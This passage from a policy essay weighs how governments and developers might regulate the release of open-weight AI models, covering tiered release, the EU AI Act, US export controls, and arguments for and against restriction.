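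Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer gives more people access to a model as evidence accumulates that it is safe. Vetted testers might get the model first, then paying customers, and finally anyone who wants the weights. But a developer that profits from publishing early has little reason to wait unless someone requires it.

Voluntary rules have a mixed record. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They also note that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Z.ai's short delay in August 2026 shows that Chinese developers sometimes wait without being forced to, but the company itself decided how long to wait and when the model was ready.

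In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes putting Chinese models through the same mandatory safety tests as any others. A government outside China can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, but it can forbid local businesses to offer one that hasn't been tested. That threat is considerable because Chinese developers receive most of what American businesses spend on open models. Such a rule would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights from a foreign site.

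### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the most developed law on the subject. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights, although protection from theft means little after publication. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code that accompanies the Act acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor published models, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning companies that build on the model.

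The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* saw this article as the earliest likely basis for a government to restrict a release. Withdrawing a published model can remove the official download and stop European companies from selling access, but it can't retrieve copies already downloaded, so the power would be much more useful before publication.

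The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers, and a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $2 billion would pay at most $60 million, about an eighth of the profit in the example at the start of this section. The loss of European customers might deter a developer more than a fine, but a developer with no European customers could ignore both.

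### American measures and the reach of export controls

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality.

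Such an order can't restrict weights that are already public. Applied before publication, it could stop an American developer from releasing weights at all, because anyone abroad could download them. This might be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

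The government has also set up a framework under which developers can give it early access to their best models. It is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes it as licensing in practice. In October, the government still hadn't published the framework, so developers couldn't tell which models it covered or plan releases around it. Chinese developers also have little reason to take part. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that any government risk review should include them.

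A federal bill proposed in the summer would have gone further. It would have required public safety frameworks and incident reports, and given the government emergency power to shut models down. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill did not require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe below any particular level, and that it would permanently override state laws.

Export controls on Chinese models make even less sense, because an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. Some officials nevertheless suggested such controls in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, as retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training their models on the output of American ones. Limits on advanced chips take effect before a model exists. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that these limits restrict Chinese companies'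 computing power, but they did not prevent DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models. The limits may still give defenders more time to prepare by making Chinese models lag further behind American ones, but they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

### Choices that could enable an attack

The companies that distribute a model also affect what happens after its release. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to such an attack. Developers choose what a model learns and whether to publish it, distributors choose which models to host and whom to serve, and governments choose what to require of both. American law applies to an American company that hosts a Chinese model, even though it may not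 reach the model's developer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most restrictions, also calls for policymakers to pay more attention to the companies that provide access.

The Belfer paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. In an interview titled *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Casper expects a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and thinks the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

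This forecast is testable, since an attack using a well-protected closed model would count against it. But it is not very bold, because it covers every model except the best-guarded ones. Investigators might also struggle to check it if the attackers had run a model privately and destroyed their machines. If Casper is right, attackers could respond to restrictions on open weights by using a paid closed model with weak safeguards, so a rule on release would need to come with minimum safeguards for closed models.

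### The case against restriction

Restrictions have drawbacks even when they work. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. The controls would probably also slow American innovation while doing little about misuse in the United States. Enforcement would be even harder if it covered private copies, because inspectors would need to search the computers of people who had done nothing wrong.

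The people who enforce restrictions also gain power over everyone else's access to AI. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only AI that users can truly own, but accepts that they make it impossible to keep criminals out. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns of a small, unelected group controlling advanced AI, and would limit safety rules to specific, measurable risks. By that standard, a general licence would be harder to defend than a review limited to models that are far ahead of others at the most damaging cyberattacks or can give novices serious help with biological weapons. But the biological risk is the hardest to measure, so a strict demand for measurement could rule out action where a mistake would do the most harm.

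There is also a case for letting individual developers decide. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent. The mathematical model gives this some support, because a beneficial release almost always happens when several developers can each make it. The case is weaker if many possible releases are harmful or if mistakes can't be reversed, and nobody can reverse the publication of weights.

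The strongest practical objection is that only cautious developers may comply. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. If both publish, users gain $7 billion and attackers do $9 billion of damage, a net loss of $2 billion. If only the less cautious developer publishes, users gain $5 billion, but the damage is still $9 billion because attackers need just one of the models, so the net loss rises to $4 billion. If neither publishes, the net loss is zero. A rule that only one developer follows can therefore be worse than no rule, unless that developer's model is more dangerous than anything its rivals would release.

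American rules alone could easily have this result, since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. China's government is better placed to stop those companies from releasing harmful models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI already apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous capabilities. China would benefit from extending the rules, because an epidemic that began with a Chinese model could kill people in China too.
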